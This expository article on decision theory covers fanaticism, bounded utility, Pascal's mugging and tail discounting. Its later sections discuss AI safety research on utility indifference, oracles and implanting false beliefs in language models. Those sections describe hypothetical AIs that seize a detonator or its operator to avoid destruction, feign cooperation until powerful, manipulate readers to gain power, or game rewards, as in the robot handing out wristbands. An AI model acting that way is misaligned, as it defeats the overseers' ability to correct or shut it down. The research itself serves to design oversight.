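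3. G is at least as good as G(k), because replacing good prizes with nothing can't improve a lottery.
4. By independence, a chance p of playing G, with nothing otherwise, is at least as good as a chance p of playing G(k). The expected utility of the latter is at least p × k.
5. However small p is, we can choose a k above 1/p. The chance of playing G is then better than B.

G is better than B, and B is better than nothing, so continuity requires some chance of G to be exactly as good as B. But every chance above zero is better than B, and a zero chance is worse, so continuity fails. The same argument with ever worse outcomes shows that utility must also have a lower limit. Step 3 adds a dominance principle to the four axioms, but that principle is very hard to reject. Beckstead and Thomas trace the conflict with continuity back to Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

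An agent can avoid the result by refusing to consider infinite lotteries, but this may be difficult in ordinary decisions. Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, thinks there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like. Someone who gives each some credence faces an infinite lottery whenever they act. Another option is to weaken the axioms for infinite cases. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, cites a consistent theory by Zachary Goodsell that allows unbounded utility and keeps many principles of expected utility theory, but gives up the infinite form of independence.

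### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth any finite sacrifice. Continuity excludes infinite utilities, so a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent can reject his wager as he stated it. But enormous finite stakes cause a similar problem.

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 with that many layers. The number in the threat is inconceivably larger. The threat is absurdly unlikely, but is its probability so small that the expected loss of life matters less than five dollars?

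The difficulty is greatest for an agent that assigns higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, a common way to formalize a preference for simple explanations. Writing 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols. Adding another arrow makes the description slightly longer, and the threat slightly less probable, but it increases the number of victims enormously.

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a reward the next day. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the mugger will keep his word, an offer of 2,000 times the wallet's contents is a good deal. Pascal replies that the mugger is even less likely to deliver such a large reward. The mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger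 insists that his powers are finite, so Pascal can't object that the idea of infinite value is confused.

Someone could avoid paying by lowering their credence in proportion to the size of the claim. Yudkowsky explains the problem with this in *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, and we give this a probability of one in a googolplex. He then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Even if this is 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely when he is telling the truth than when he isn't, the exponent in our odds against him falls only from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ − 100, so we would have to go on disbelieving him whatever he did.

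Bounded utility also lets an agent refuse without distorting its beliefs. If losing five dollars lowers an agent's utility by a billionth of the whole scale, and its credence in the threat is one in a trillion, it should keep its money, however many people the mugger threatens. At a credence of one in a million, it might still have to pay. As with the rescaled bets on a coin, we can't tell from a refusal alone whether the agent has a tiny credence in the threat or a bounded utility function.

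### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas found a more general form of the problem, which doesn't assume expected utility theory. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. The next ticket offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by a tenth of a percent.

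| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who makes all of them will almost certainly die that night. The numbers don't have to be these. If every slight fall in probability can be outweighed by a large enough increase in the prize, then a finite chain of improvements leads from any sure good down to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Every theory must therefore accept one of three consequences:

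- Recklessness, which is Beckstead and Thomas's name for fanaticism. Some large enough prize is worth swapping a sure good for, however small the chance of getting it.
- Timidity. At some point a prize becomes slightly less likely, and no increase in its size, however vast, makes up for this.
- Intransitivity. Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

An agent whose utility is proportional to years of life makes every trade. An agent with a utility of n/(n + 100) for n years makes only five, which leaves it with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. It would refuse the sixth trade however many years were offered, because it already has more than 99.9% of the utility that any number of years could give at a probability of 99.5%.

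This may look sensible when the prize is already so large, but a timid agent also has to refuse improvements to unlikely prizes. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. We change it so that 99% of the winning tickets save 10,000 people and the other 1% save 999. We then change these numbers to 100,000 and 998, and continue in the same way. Each change multiplies the number saved by 99% of the winning tickets by ten, while the rest save one person fewer. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves no one. In some version of this example, a timid theory implies that the final raffle is not better than the first, and so that at least one of the changes is not an improvement.

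Bounded utility has other strange results. Suppose an agent's utility from 10 billion years of happy life is already close to the upper limit. One coin toss gives those 10 billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent may prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery lowers its utility more than the extra happy years raise it.

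Even with a limit on utility, a very unlikely possibility can still decide a choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Its citizens must choose between an option that benefits everyone alive if the past was good, as it almost certainly was, and one that benefits a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit and further benefits add almost no utility, so the citizens may have to choose the second option.

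### Arguments for accepting fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. In one example, $2,000 could buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria. Or it could fund research with a tiny chance of discovering how to run conscious minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future, which would bring infinitely many happy lives into existence. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, even if the number of lives is finite, as long as it is large enough.

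This is very counterintuitive, but people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study Wilkinson cites, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes are a reason to distrust a strong feeling that a tiny chance can't matter, but they don't show that the feeling is wrong when someone fully understands the probability.

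Wilkinson also argues that if each life is worth as much as the last, our preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when we multiply all the numbers of lives by the same amount. The agent with a utility of n/(n + 1,000) breaks this rule. It prefers a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but it prefers saving one million for certain to a 90% chance of saving two million. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reply by defending attitudes to risk that depend on how much is at stake. The reply is reasonable, since an agent can value each life equally and still be more cautious when the stakes are larger. But the agent's utility then no longer measures the value of the lives saved.

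A stronger argument concerns people whom our choice can't affect. The table adapts Russell's simplified version of an argument from Beckstead and Thomas. We can either save one person for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of saving three. The number of happy lives in a distant galaxy depends on the same random event as the gamble, but not on our choice.

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
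|---|---|---|---|
| Saved here by the safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saved here by the risky option | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the risky option | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both options lead to a total of one, two or three lives. The risky option gives a 40% chance of three and a 30% chance of one, while the safe option gives a 30% chance of three and a 40% chance of one. If only the total matters, the risky option is clearly better. If lives in a distant galaxy should make no difference to our choice, the risky option must also be better when that galaxy is empty.

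With more columns, the same construction shows that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 people is better than saving one for certain. It works for any probability and any sure number of lives, so the result is fanaticism. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to let distant lives affect what they should do here. For example, an agent that maximises the expected square root of total lives prefers the safe option if the galaxy is empty, but the risky option in the case shown.

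Wilkinson makes a similar argument about uncertainty that is independent of our choice. Someone who rejects fanaticism doesn't think some risky option is better than a safe one. But if they are uncertain enough about how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, adding this uncertainty to both options makes the risky one better. They know that years of archaeology would remove the uncertainty, and that whatever they discovered, they would no longer think the risky option better. It seems absurd that they should need to do the research before accepting a conclusion they can already predict.

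### Russell's reply

Russell shows that the general principles behind these arguments conflict with fanaticism. One such principle is that lives elsewhere never matter to a choice here. Let W be a St Petersburg game played for lives, with a 1/2 chance of two, a 1/4 chance of four, and so on. Let X have the same probabilities but one life fewer in every case, so it gives one, three, seven and so on. W is obviously better than X.

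Suppose we toss an extra coin. If it lands heads, X gives one life here, and a similar lottery, Y, gives one life fewer than twice the result of W in a distant galaxy. If it lands tails, X and Y swap amounts. Each then has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, and so on, as required. Together, they always give exactly twice as many lives as W. But W is better than X here and better than Y far away, so if lives elsewhere never affect these comparisons, two copies of W must be better than X and Y together. This is impossible if only the number of lives matters, because the totals are always equal.

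The principle behind the archaeology argument fails in a similar way. It holds that one option isn't better than another if we know we wouldn't think it better after learning more. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg games, and the second is better because it pays slightly more at every stage. Once we learn what the second game paid, we would prefer the first, still unplayed, whatever the prize was. The principle therefore wrongly implies that the second game isn't better.

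If we restrict both principles to finite lotteries, these contradictions disappear. The first principle still gives an argument for fanaticism, and the table above relies on nothing more. The second gives a weaker argument, which needs further assumptions and shows only that an agent must be fanatical about either very good outcomes or very bad ones. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident either way. As in the proof about bounded utility, the disagreement depends on whether infinite lotteries are included. Someone who thinks only finite lotteries are real has good reasons to accept fanaticism, while someone who wants principles that also hold for infinite lotteries has good reasons to reject it.

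### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the idea in 2019, named it "Nicolausian discounting". According to Wilkinson, one of Monton's arguments is that maximising expected value is usually justified by its results in the long run, but a human life is too short for extreme long shots to be likely to succeed. Someone who accepts ten one-in-a-trillion gambles a day for 80 years has about one chance in 3.4 million of ever winning. Wilkinson grants that this argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves, but replies that countless people make moral decisions, so their long shots will sometimes succeed.

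Specifying exactly which probabilities to ignore is difficult. If we ignore outcomes with tiny probabilities, the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. "Ten happy years" may have a probability of 1/2, but each detailed way of spending those years has a tiny probability, so an agent that ignores all of them would be indifferent to the ten years. If a lottery can give any length of life between zero and one year, each exact length has a probability of zero, and we can't ignore them all.

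Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, called tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst possible results of each option up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. This no longer depends on how we divide the outcomes, but it still needs a threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance slightly above it of saving one person counts for more than a chance slightly below it of saving 10⁸⁰ people. With the same threshold, an agent that values each year equally also still accepts the devil's first 11,507 trades, which leave it with barely more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving the night.

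The rule breaks the independence axiom even for finite lotteries. With this threshold, an agent can prefer a 1-in-60,000 chance of saving a billion people to saving one person for certain. If we replace each option with a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of saving no one, the chance of saving a billion falls to 1 in 120,000. The agent now ignores that chance and prefers the 50% chance of saving one person. The rule also ignores a single 1-in-200,000 risk of death, but a person who takes that risk 200,000 times has about a 63% chance of dying.

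Tarsney points out that real decisions rarely involve a tiny probability. Someone who votes, or who works to prevent human extinction, slightly changes a probability that was already substantial. If the risk of extinction is 50% and a project would reduce it by one in a billion, tail discounting gives the same answer as ordinary expected value, because neither survival nor extinction is improbable enough to ignore. Kosonen likewise argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for prioritizing the far future.

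Small changes in probability can still matter when utility is bounded. Suppose extinction has utility 0, a flourishing future has utility 0.999999, and the upper limit is 1. Improving the flourishing future can add at most 0.000001, while reducing the risk of extinction by two in a million adds almost twice as much.

Tarsney proves that ignoring all small changes in probability leads to a cycle. Suppose there are a million equally likely states, and an agent starts with 1,000,001 units of some good in each. A trade would take away a million units in the first state and add one unit in each of the others. The agent accepts, since it ignores one-in-a-million changes. It then accepts the same trade for the second state, and so on. After a million trades, every state has lost a million units once and gained one unit 999,999 times. The agent now has 1,000,000 units whatever happens, one fewer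 than it started with.

### Ranking some goods above others

Another approach gives up the continuity axiom. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that an agent whose preferences obey the other axioms can be described by a list of utilities in order of importance. The agent compares lotteries by the expected value of the first utility, and considers the second only if those expected values are exactly equal. We call such utilities lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the second.

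Suppose an agent's first utility is 1 if it survives the night and 0 if it doesn't, and its second is the number of happy years it gets. It refuses even the devil's first trade, because no number of years can make up for any extra risk of dying tonight. It would also refuse to cross a road to collect a million dollars. Since almost every action slightly changes the chance of death, exact ties in the first utility are extremely rare, so the second hardly ever affects what the agent does.

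Ranked utilities give some long shots more influence over an agent's choices. If saving a life ranks above any amount of money, the agent will give up everything it owns for a one-in-a-googol chance of saving one person, so the mugger's offer works without 3^^^^3 victims. Ranked utilities do describe Pascal's original wager, in which eternal happiness ranks above all earthly goods. But they don't solve the St Petersburg problem for goods of the same rank. Tarsney reports that Russell and Yoaav Isaacs found the arguments for bounded utility still require a limit within each rank.

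### What each remedy costs

Accepting fanaticism preserves the simple idea that twice as many lives are twice as important, but it is hard to accept fanaticism for finite prizes and reject it for infinite ones. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a vast number of happy years to any sure lifespan must like the same chance of living forever at least as much. They will therefore give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but instead spends nearly everything on research into infinite value, and continues until it has no doubt left that infinite value is impossible, even though it is almost certain of this from the start.

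Uncertainty about morality makes fanaticism difficult to escape. Suppose a person gives most of their credence to a theory on which value is bounded, and a little to one on which it isn't. If they apply expected utility to this uncertainty and prefer any option that both theories favour, Harsanyi's theorem implies that their own utility is a weighted sum of the two theories' utilities. If both theories count extra lives as good, the sum has no upper limit, however small the second theory's weight. The person can avoid this by following only the theory they find more plausible, but then they ignore the other even when the stakes are high.

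Tarsney prefers to give up completeness, so that an agent may regard an extreme long shot as neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a sure good. The agent can then decline the long shot without having to value every long shot in the same way. It can avoid certain losses by treating each choice as a new preference and sticking to it. But the theory then provides no guidance in the cases where people most want it.

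Bounded utility is the only one of these remedies that keeps all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for every lottery, finite or infinite. This gives an agent committed to the axioms a strong reason to adopt it, but bounded utility conflicts with the view that goodness is the sum of the good in each life. If the number of good lives has no limit, that sum has no limit either, so bounded utility can't be a positive affine transformation of it, as Bernoulli's hypothesis requires. Anyone who accepts both this view of goodness and the axioms for infinite lotteries must give up Bernoulli's hypothesis and allow that each additional million people saved adds the same amount of good but counts for less and less in a gamble.

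## How changing utilities can imitate changing beliefs

We can change what an expected-utility maximiser does by changing either its probabilities or its utilities. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives the example of two billionaires, April and Autumn. Both think that AI safety research has a 0.001% chance of success, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The research is therefore worth 100,000 lives on average, and they can do more good by paying for malaria prevention. April later decides that the chance of success is 10%. Autumn still thinks it is 0.001%, but new moral arguments persuade her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now values the research at a billion lives and funds it.

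Stuart Armstrong has proposed changing an artificial agent's utilities so that it acts as if it had a false belief, while its actual beliefs stay accurate. For example, a designer might want a system to act as if nobody will read its answers, because it would then have no reason to manipulate its readers.

### Doubling the odds or doubling the utilities

In *Utility vs Probability* (2015), Armstrong derived the basic result for an event X that the agent cannot influence. Suppose X has a probability of 0.2. Action A yields 10 units of utility if X happens and 0 otherwise, while action B yields 4 units if X doesn't happen and 0 otherwise. Doubling the odds of X from 1:4 to 2:4 raises its probability to 1/3.

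| | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Odds of X doubled | 1/3 × 10 = 3.33 | 2/3 × 4 = 2.67 |
| Utilities doubled in worlds where X happens | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |

The original agent chooses B, and either change makes it choose A. The scores in the last row are 1.2 times those in the row above, which makes no difference to the choice.

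The same is true of any positive factor k. Let u(a|X) be the expected utility of action a if X happens, and u(a|¬X) its expected utility if X doesn't. Multiplying the odds of X by k gives action a the score

[k·P(X)·u(a|X) + P(¬X)·u(a|¬X)] / [k·P(X) + P(¬X)].

Multiplying the utilities in X-worlds by k gives only the numerator of this fraction. The denominator is the same for every action because the agent can't influence X, so both changes rank the actions in the same order. In the example, A becomes the better choice once k is above 1.6.

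We can put the zero of utility anywhere before doubling, because the difference between A and B in the worlds where X happens will double regardless. If we first add 100 to every utility, A scores 124 after the doubling and B scores 123.2, so A is still ahead by 0.8. The zero would matter if the agent could influence X, because its position would then affect how much the agent wanted X to happen.

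The new utilities are not a positive affine transformation of the old ones, so the agent's preferences have changed. The designer can make this change only if the outcomes specify whether X happened, which makes the utilities state-dependent. Rescaling Mr Smith's credences and utilities in opposite directions left his bets the same. Here the designer changes only the utilities, and the agent behaves as if its credences had changed.

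### What happens when the agent learns more

The match still holds after new evidence arrives, as it did with the rescaled bets on a coin. The evidence and the designer's factor k both multiply the odds of X, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Suppose the agent sees evidence that is twice as likely if X is false as if X is true. Its odds for X fall from 1:4 to 1:8. With doubled utilities, A scores 20/9, or 2.22, and B scores 32/9, or 3.56. For an agent that started with doubled odds of 2:4, the odds fall to 2:8, so A scores 2 and B scores 3.2. Both agents go back to choosing B, which scores 1.6 times as much as A in each case.

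An example of Armstrong's shows that this works only if the altered belief concerns whole worlds. Suppose a designer wants an agent to act as if a fair coin had a 2/3 chance of landing heads. If the designer gives the agent a prior belief that the coin is biased, its credence in heads will approach 1/2 as it studies the coin. But if the designer doubles the agent's utilities in worlds where the toss lands heads, the agent will act as if the chance were 2/3 however much data it collects.

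For instance, suppose the agent is 90% confident that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and 10% confident that it is fair. Its credence in heads is then 65%. It now sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. A fair coin is about 361 times as likely as the biased one to produce this sequence, so the agent's credence that the coin is biased falls to 2.4%, and its credence in heads falls to 50.4%.

A bias would affect every toss, so past tosses are evidence about it. The doubled utilities concern only one future toss, and if the agent knows the coin is fair, past tosses are no evidence about how that one will land. But suppose an agent is convinced, for no reason, that tomorrow's toss is special, with odds of 2 to 1 on heads. Today's tosses would give it no evidence against that belief either, so Armstrong's conclusion that altered utilities match altered priors only when the factor is zero is too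 strong.

A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives another example in which evidence can seem to break the equivalence. The founder of a startup has a 10% chance of making $9 billion, but feels more comfortable thinking of it as a 90% chance of $1 billion. Either way, the startup is worth $0.9 billion on average. Then the founder sees evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. The true probability rises from 10% to 18%, which makes the startup worth $1.64 billion. The founder's 90% rises only to 95%, which makes it worth $0.95 billion. To get the right value with a $1 billion payoff, the founder would need a probability of 164%.

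The founder's mistake was to rescale only the prize. A founder who raises the probability of success from 10% to 90% must also divide every utility by nine in worlds where the startup would succeed, and multiply every utility by nine in worlds where it would fail. Suppose the founder values every dollar equally and could sell the idea today for $1.2 billion. The sale's utility of 1.2 then becomes 0.13 in worlds where the startup would succeed and 10.8 in worlds where it would fail. Before the evidence, selling is better, with an expected utility of 1.2 against 0.9 for the startup. Afterwards, keeping the startup is better, with 0.95 against 0.69 for the sale. The true probabilities lead to the same choices, because the sale stays at 1.2 while the startup rises from 0.9 to 1.64.

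### Which changes can imitate which

A reply to *Utility vs Probability* extends the result to any number of possible worlds. An agent with prior probabilities p for these worlds chooses between two actions after seeing some evidence. For each world, we subtract the expected utility of action 0 from that of action 1 and multiply the difference by the world's prior probability. In the example above, with A as action 1, this gives 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the world with X and 0.8 × (−4) = −3.2 for the world without it.

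These numbers determine what the agent will do after any evidence. The agent multiplies each number by the probability of the evidence in that world, adds up the results, and takes action 1 if the total is above zero. We can write the list of numbers as p∗Mu, where u is the list of utilities and ∗ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. M is a matrix with a row for each world and a column for each outcome. Each entry of M is how much more likely action 1 is than action 0 to lead to that outcome in that world.

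Suppose an agent's real credences are p′, and we want it to behave as if they were p. We need new utilities u′ such that p′∗Mu′ = p∗Mu, so in each world i we multiply the difference in utility between the two actions by pᵢ/p′ᵢ. We can make the agent ignore a world it considers possible by setting this difference to zero. But if the agent gives zero probability to a world that we want it to take seriously, no utility is large enough to make that world count.

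We also have to be able to set the difference between the actions separately in each world, which requires M to have a right inverse. M can have one only if there are more outcomes than worlds, because there is one equation for each world and one unknown for each outcome. According to the reply, M should have one in most practical cases because there will be more worlds than outcomes, but this reverses the condition.

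Suppose an agent must choose between bet A, which wins if X happens, and bet B, which wins if X doesn't happen, and the only outcomes are winning and losing. If X has a probability of 0.2, an agent that prefers winning will choose B, however strongly it prefers winning. To make it act as if X were likely, the designer must be able to give "winning when X happens" a higher utility than "winning when X doesn't happen". If outcomes include the state of the world, suitable utilities exist for any world the agent considers possible.

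Changing beliefs is less powerful than changing utilities, because probabilities can't be negative. If two utility functions disagree about which action is better in some world, no change in that world's probability will make up for the difference. Suppose one walker takes an umbrella only to keep off the rain, and another loves getting wet and uses an umbrella only as a sunshade. Signs of rain make the first walker more inclined to take the umbrella and the second less inclined. We can't make the first walker behave like the second by changing how likely the first thinks rain is.

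### Acting as if an event were impossible

If the designer multiplies the utilities in some worlds by zero, the agent acts as if those worlds could not occur. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this effective disbelief with bets on a coin. An agent that thinks a coin can only land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward.

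Their Theorem 13 states this generally. Let Z be an event that the agent can't influence, R its reward, and c any constant. An agent that maximises R and treats Z as impossible behaves the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs whose reward is c if Z happens and R if it doesn't.

To prove this, let V be the expected value of R under some policy, given that Z doesn't happen. The agent that treats Z as impossible ranks policies by V. The agent with accurate beliefs ranks them by P(Z)·c + (1 − P(Z))·V. Since P(Z) is the same for every policy, the second score is a positive affine transformation of the first as long as Z isn't certain to happen, so the two agents rank all policies in the same order.

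Armstrong and O'Rourke apply this to a robot at a concert venue. Half the people who arrive are adults, and two-thirds of people look like the age group they belong to. The robot can give someone a wristband for buying alcohol, refuse one, or ask for ID and lose 1 point. A human then checks 1% of people and corrects any wrong decisions, and the robot loses 1 point for each correction. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without.

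The robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns it 0.99 points per person on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults. The designers therefore set its reward to zero whenever the human doesn't check IDs. The robot now acts as if the human will check every ID. In that case only adults will have wristbands at the bar, whatever the robot does at the door, so extra wristbands bring no extra sales and only risk a penalty. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look like adults.

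The designers don't have to go to zero. When someone looks under age, giving them a wristband gains the robot a sale worth 1 point in the 99% of cases without a check. In the other 1%, the robot loses an extra third of a point on average. It will refuse such people if the designers multiply all the rewards in the checked cases by more than 297, which is equivalent to making it act as if the chance of a check were above 75%. With either method, about a third of the people it serves are still minors, because many minors look like adults and the human actually checks very few people.

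### Making an agent indifferent to an explosion

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had described a way to make an agent indifferent to an event without removing its preferences about what happens afterwards. In its scenario, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. A highly intelligent AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. It would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

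The detonator contains a device that makes a quantum measurement. The result is almost always 1, which sets off the explosives, but there is a small chance of 0, which doesn't. We group together all the worlds that have the same history up to the measurement. Call one such group E, and let E₁ and E₀ be the worlds in it where the result is 1 and 0. Let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the AI's expected utility in each case. The new utility function v is the same as the old one, u, except in E₁, where

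v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

For example, suppose the AI's plans have gone well, and it expects a utility of 100 if it survives and 10 if it doesn't. The correction adds 90 to every world where the result is 1. If its plans have gone badly and it expects only 20 from surviving, the correction adds only 10. In general, the new expected utility in E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is U(E₀). The AI expects the same utility whichever result occurs, so the probability of an explosion doesn't affect its expected utility.

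One critic's example shows why the worlds being compared must share a history. Suppose the AI enters a lottery worth 99 if it wins and −1 if it loses, and arranges to be blown up if it loses. It then wins in almost all the worlds where it survives. If the correction made being destroyed as good as the average surviving world, the AI would expect about 99 whether it won or lost, and would be eager to carry out the plan. Under Armstrong's rule, the designer compares being destroyed after losing with surviving after losing, so the AI expects −1 from a loss either way and gains nothing from the plan.

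Before the measurement, both methods make the AI plan as if the result will be 0. After the measurement, the 2010 method leaves the AI with its original preferences, because the correction adds the same amount to the utility of every world that is still possible. Under effective disbelief, by contrast, nothing matters to the AI once it is sure that the excluded event has happened.

Designers can use this method without understanding the AI's goals, as long as they can adjust its utility function. But unlike a simple doubling of some utilities, the correction depends on the AI's own probabilities, so designers can't calculate it from outside. Armstrong thought the AI would be much better than people at sorting worlds by history, but that leaving the task to it could be dangerous. The calculation also fails if the AI becomes certain before the measurement that the result won't be 0, because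 U(E₀) is then an average over worlds with a total probability of zero, and working it out means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommended a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed.

### Why not change the beliefs?

Wei Dai pointed out that a change to the AI's prior would have the same effect. We set the probability of every world where the result is 1 to zero, and scale up the probabilities of the worlds where it is 0 until they sum to 1. Dai had found it hard to predict what Armstrong's AI would do until he realised that it would act as if it were certain of a 0. An AI that was certain the explosives would fail might still believe that people could stop it in other ways, so Dai expected it to seem cooperative until it was powerful enough to survive them all. Armstrong replied that it might deal with the other threats first, which would give people some time, but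 he accepted that the explosives were not an ideal example.

Armstrong agreed that the two methods have the same effect, but he preferred to change utilities for several reasons. An advanced AI might work out that people had altered its prior, and why. Because it would still prefer a 0 to a 1, it might try to restore its original beliefs. It might also observe the event it considered impossible. In *The germ of an idea*, he describes indifference as often equivalent to incorrect beliefs but less fragile.

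In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong imagines an agent that gives zero probability to the assassination of President Kennedy. If it had been in charge of his security in Dallas, it would have sent the bodyguards home. Afterwards it would think that the films were fake and the body belonged to a double. But as every attempt to expose the supposed conspiracy failed, it would come to expect more evidence of an assassination. Eventually it might decide that the gunman missed and that the president's head exploded at the same moment by some undetectable miracle. From then on, it would still hold the false belief but would predict the future almost exactly as everyone else does.

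Altering utilities doesn't prevent this odd behaviour. An agent that cares only about worlds in which Kennedy survived will also send the bodyguards home and then act as if the evidence were fake, because its actions matter to it only in those worlds. The advantage of altering utilities is that the agent still knows he is almost certainly dead, so it has no error to discover. An agent with a false belief usually has a reason to correct it, since accurate beliefs help it get what it wants. If the evidence becomes conclusive, the agent with altered utilities has nothing left to gain, while Bayes's rule is undefined for the agent with the false belief.

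Changing beliefs directly has become more practical since 2010. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes implanting false facts in language models by training them on artificial documents. The implanted beliefs were stronger when the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact clearly. How realistic the documents looked mattered much less. Such a belief is more like a belief about a coin's bias than a reweighting of whole worlds, so a model that learns from later evidence could in principle lose it.

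Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids the choice by giving the agent two models of the world. The agent learns an accurate model from its observations, plans in an edited copy, and then takes whichever action would be best in the copy. The false assumption in the copy affects what the agent chooses without affecting what it learns. Holtman had previously used a correction to the reward to stop an agent from interfering when people updated its goals. An agent with an edited planning model behaves in exactly the same way, but Holtman finds it much easier to see why.

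### Answers that nobody reads

The main intended use is for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle that gains something by influencing people could write answers that persuade them to give it more power. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an oracle whose utility depends only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it. When this happens, an automatic system waits until the truth is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the answer is not erased, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read it. Its reward is I × S, where I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, and S is a score for accuracy, like the payments to the farmer for forecasting a drought. The oracle does best by giving the answer that would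 be correct if nobody read it. It still assigns a high probability to people reading the answer, but their reaction cannot affect its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the prediction, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people read it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction, because the prediction influenced investors and customers. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on predictions that people read did not. A network rewarded for accuracy when people read its predictions would instead have predicted 10.5 for the company that would have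 made 6, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The design depends on what people do after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment, or the automatic system can't score the answer. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The erasure must also be truly random. If answers were erased only during power cuts, an oracle that cared only about erased answers would make its predictions for a world with a power cut. In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong explains that assuming an answer goes unread should change what the oracle expects in the future, but not what it thinks about the past. A noisy wire or a quantum event can achieve this if the oracle can't predict it. Holtman's version needs no real erasures, because the people in the edited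 planning model always see a blank screen. But the oracle then has to predict how people respond to a blank screen without having observed it, while real erasures provide examples to learn from.

Later proposals apply the same idea to predictive models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that people commit to ignoring a model's output in cases chosen by a true random number generator, and ask the model to predict what happens in those cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking an AI how likely an event is, assuming that the AI's answer has no influence. The paper warns that if this assumption directly contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could seem valid.

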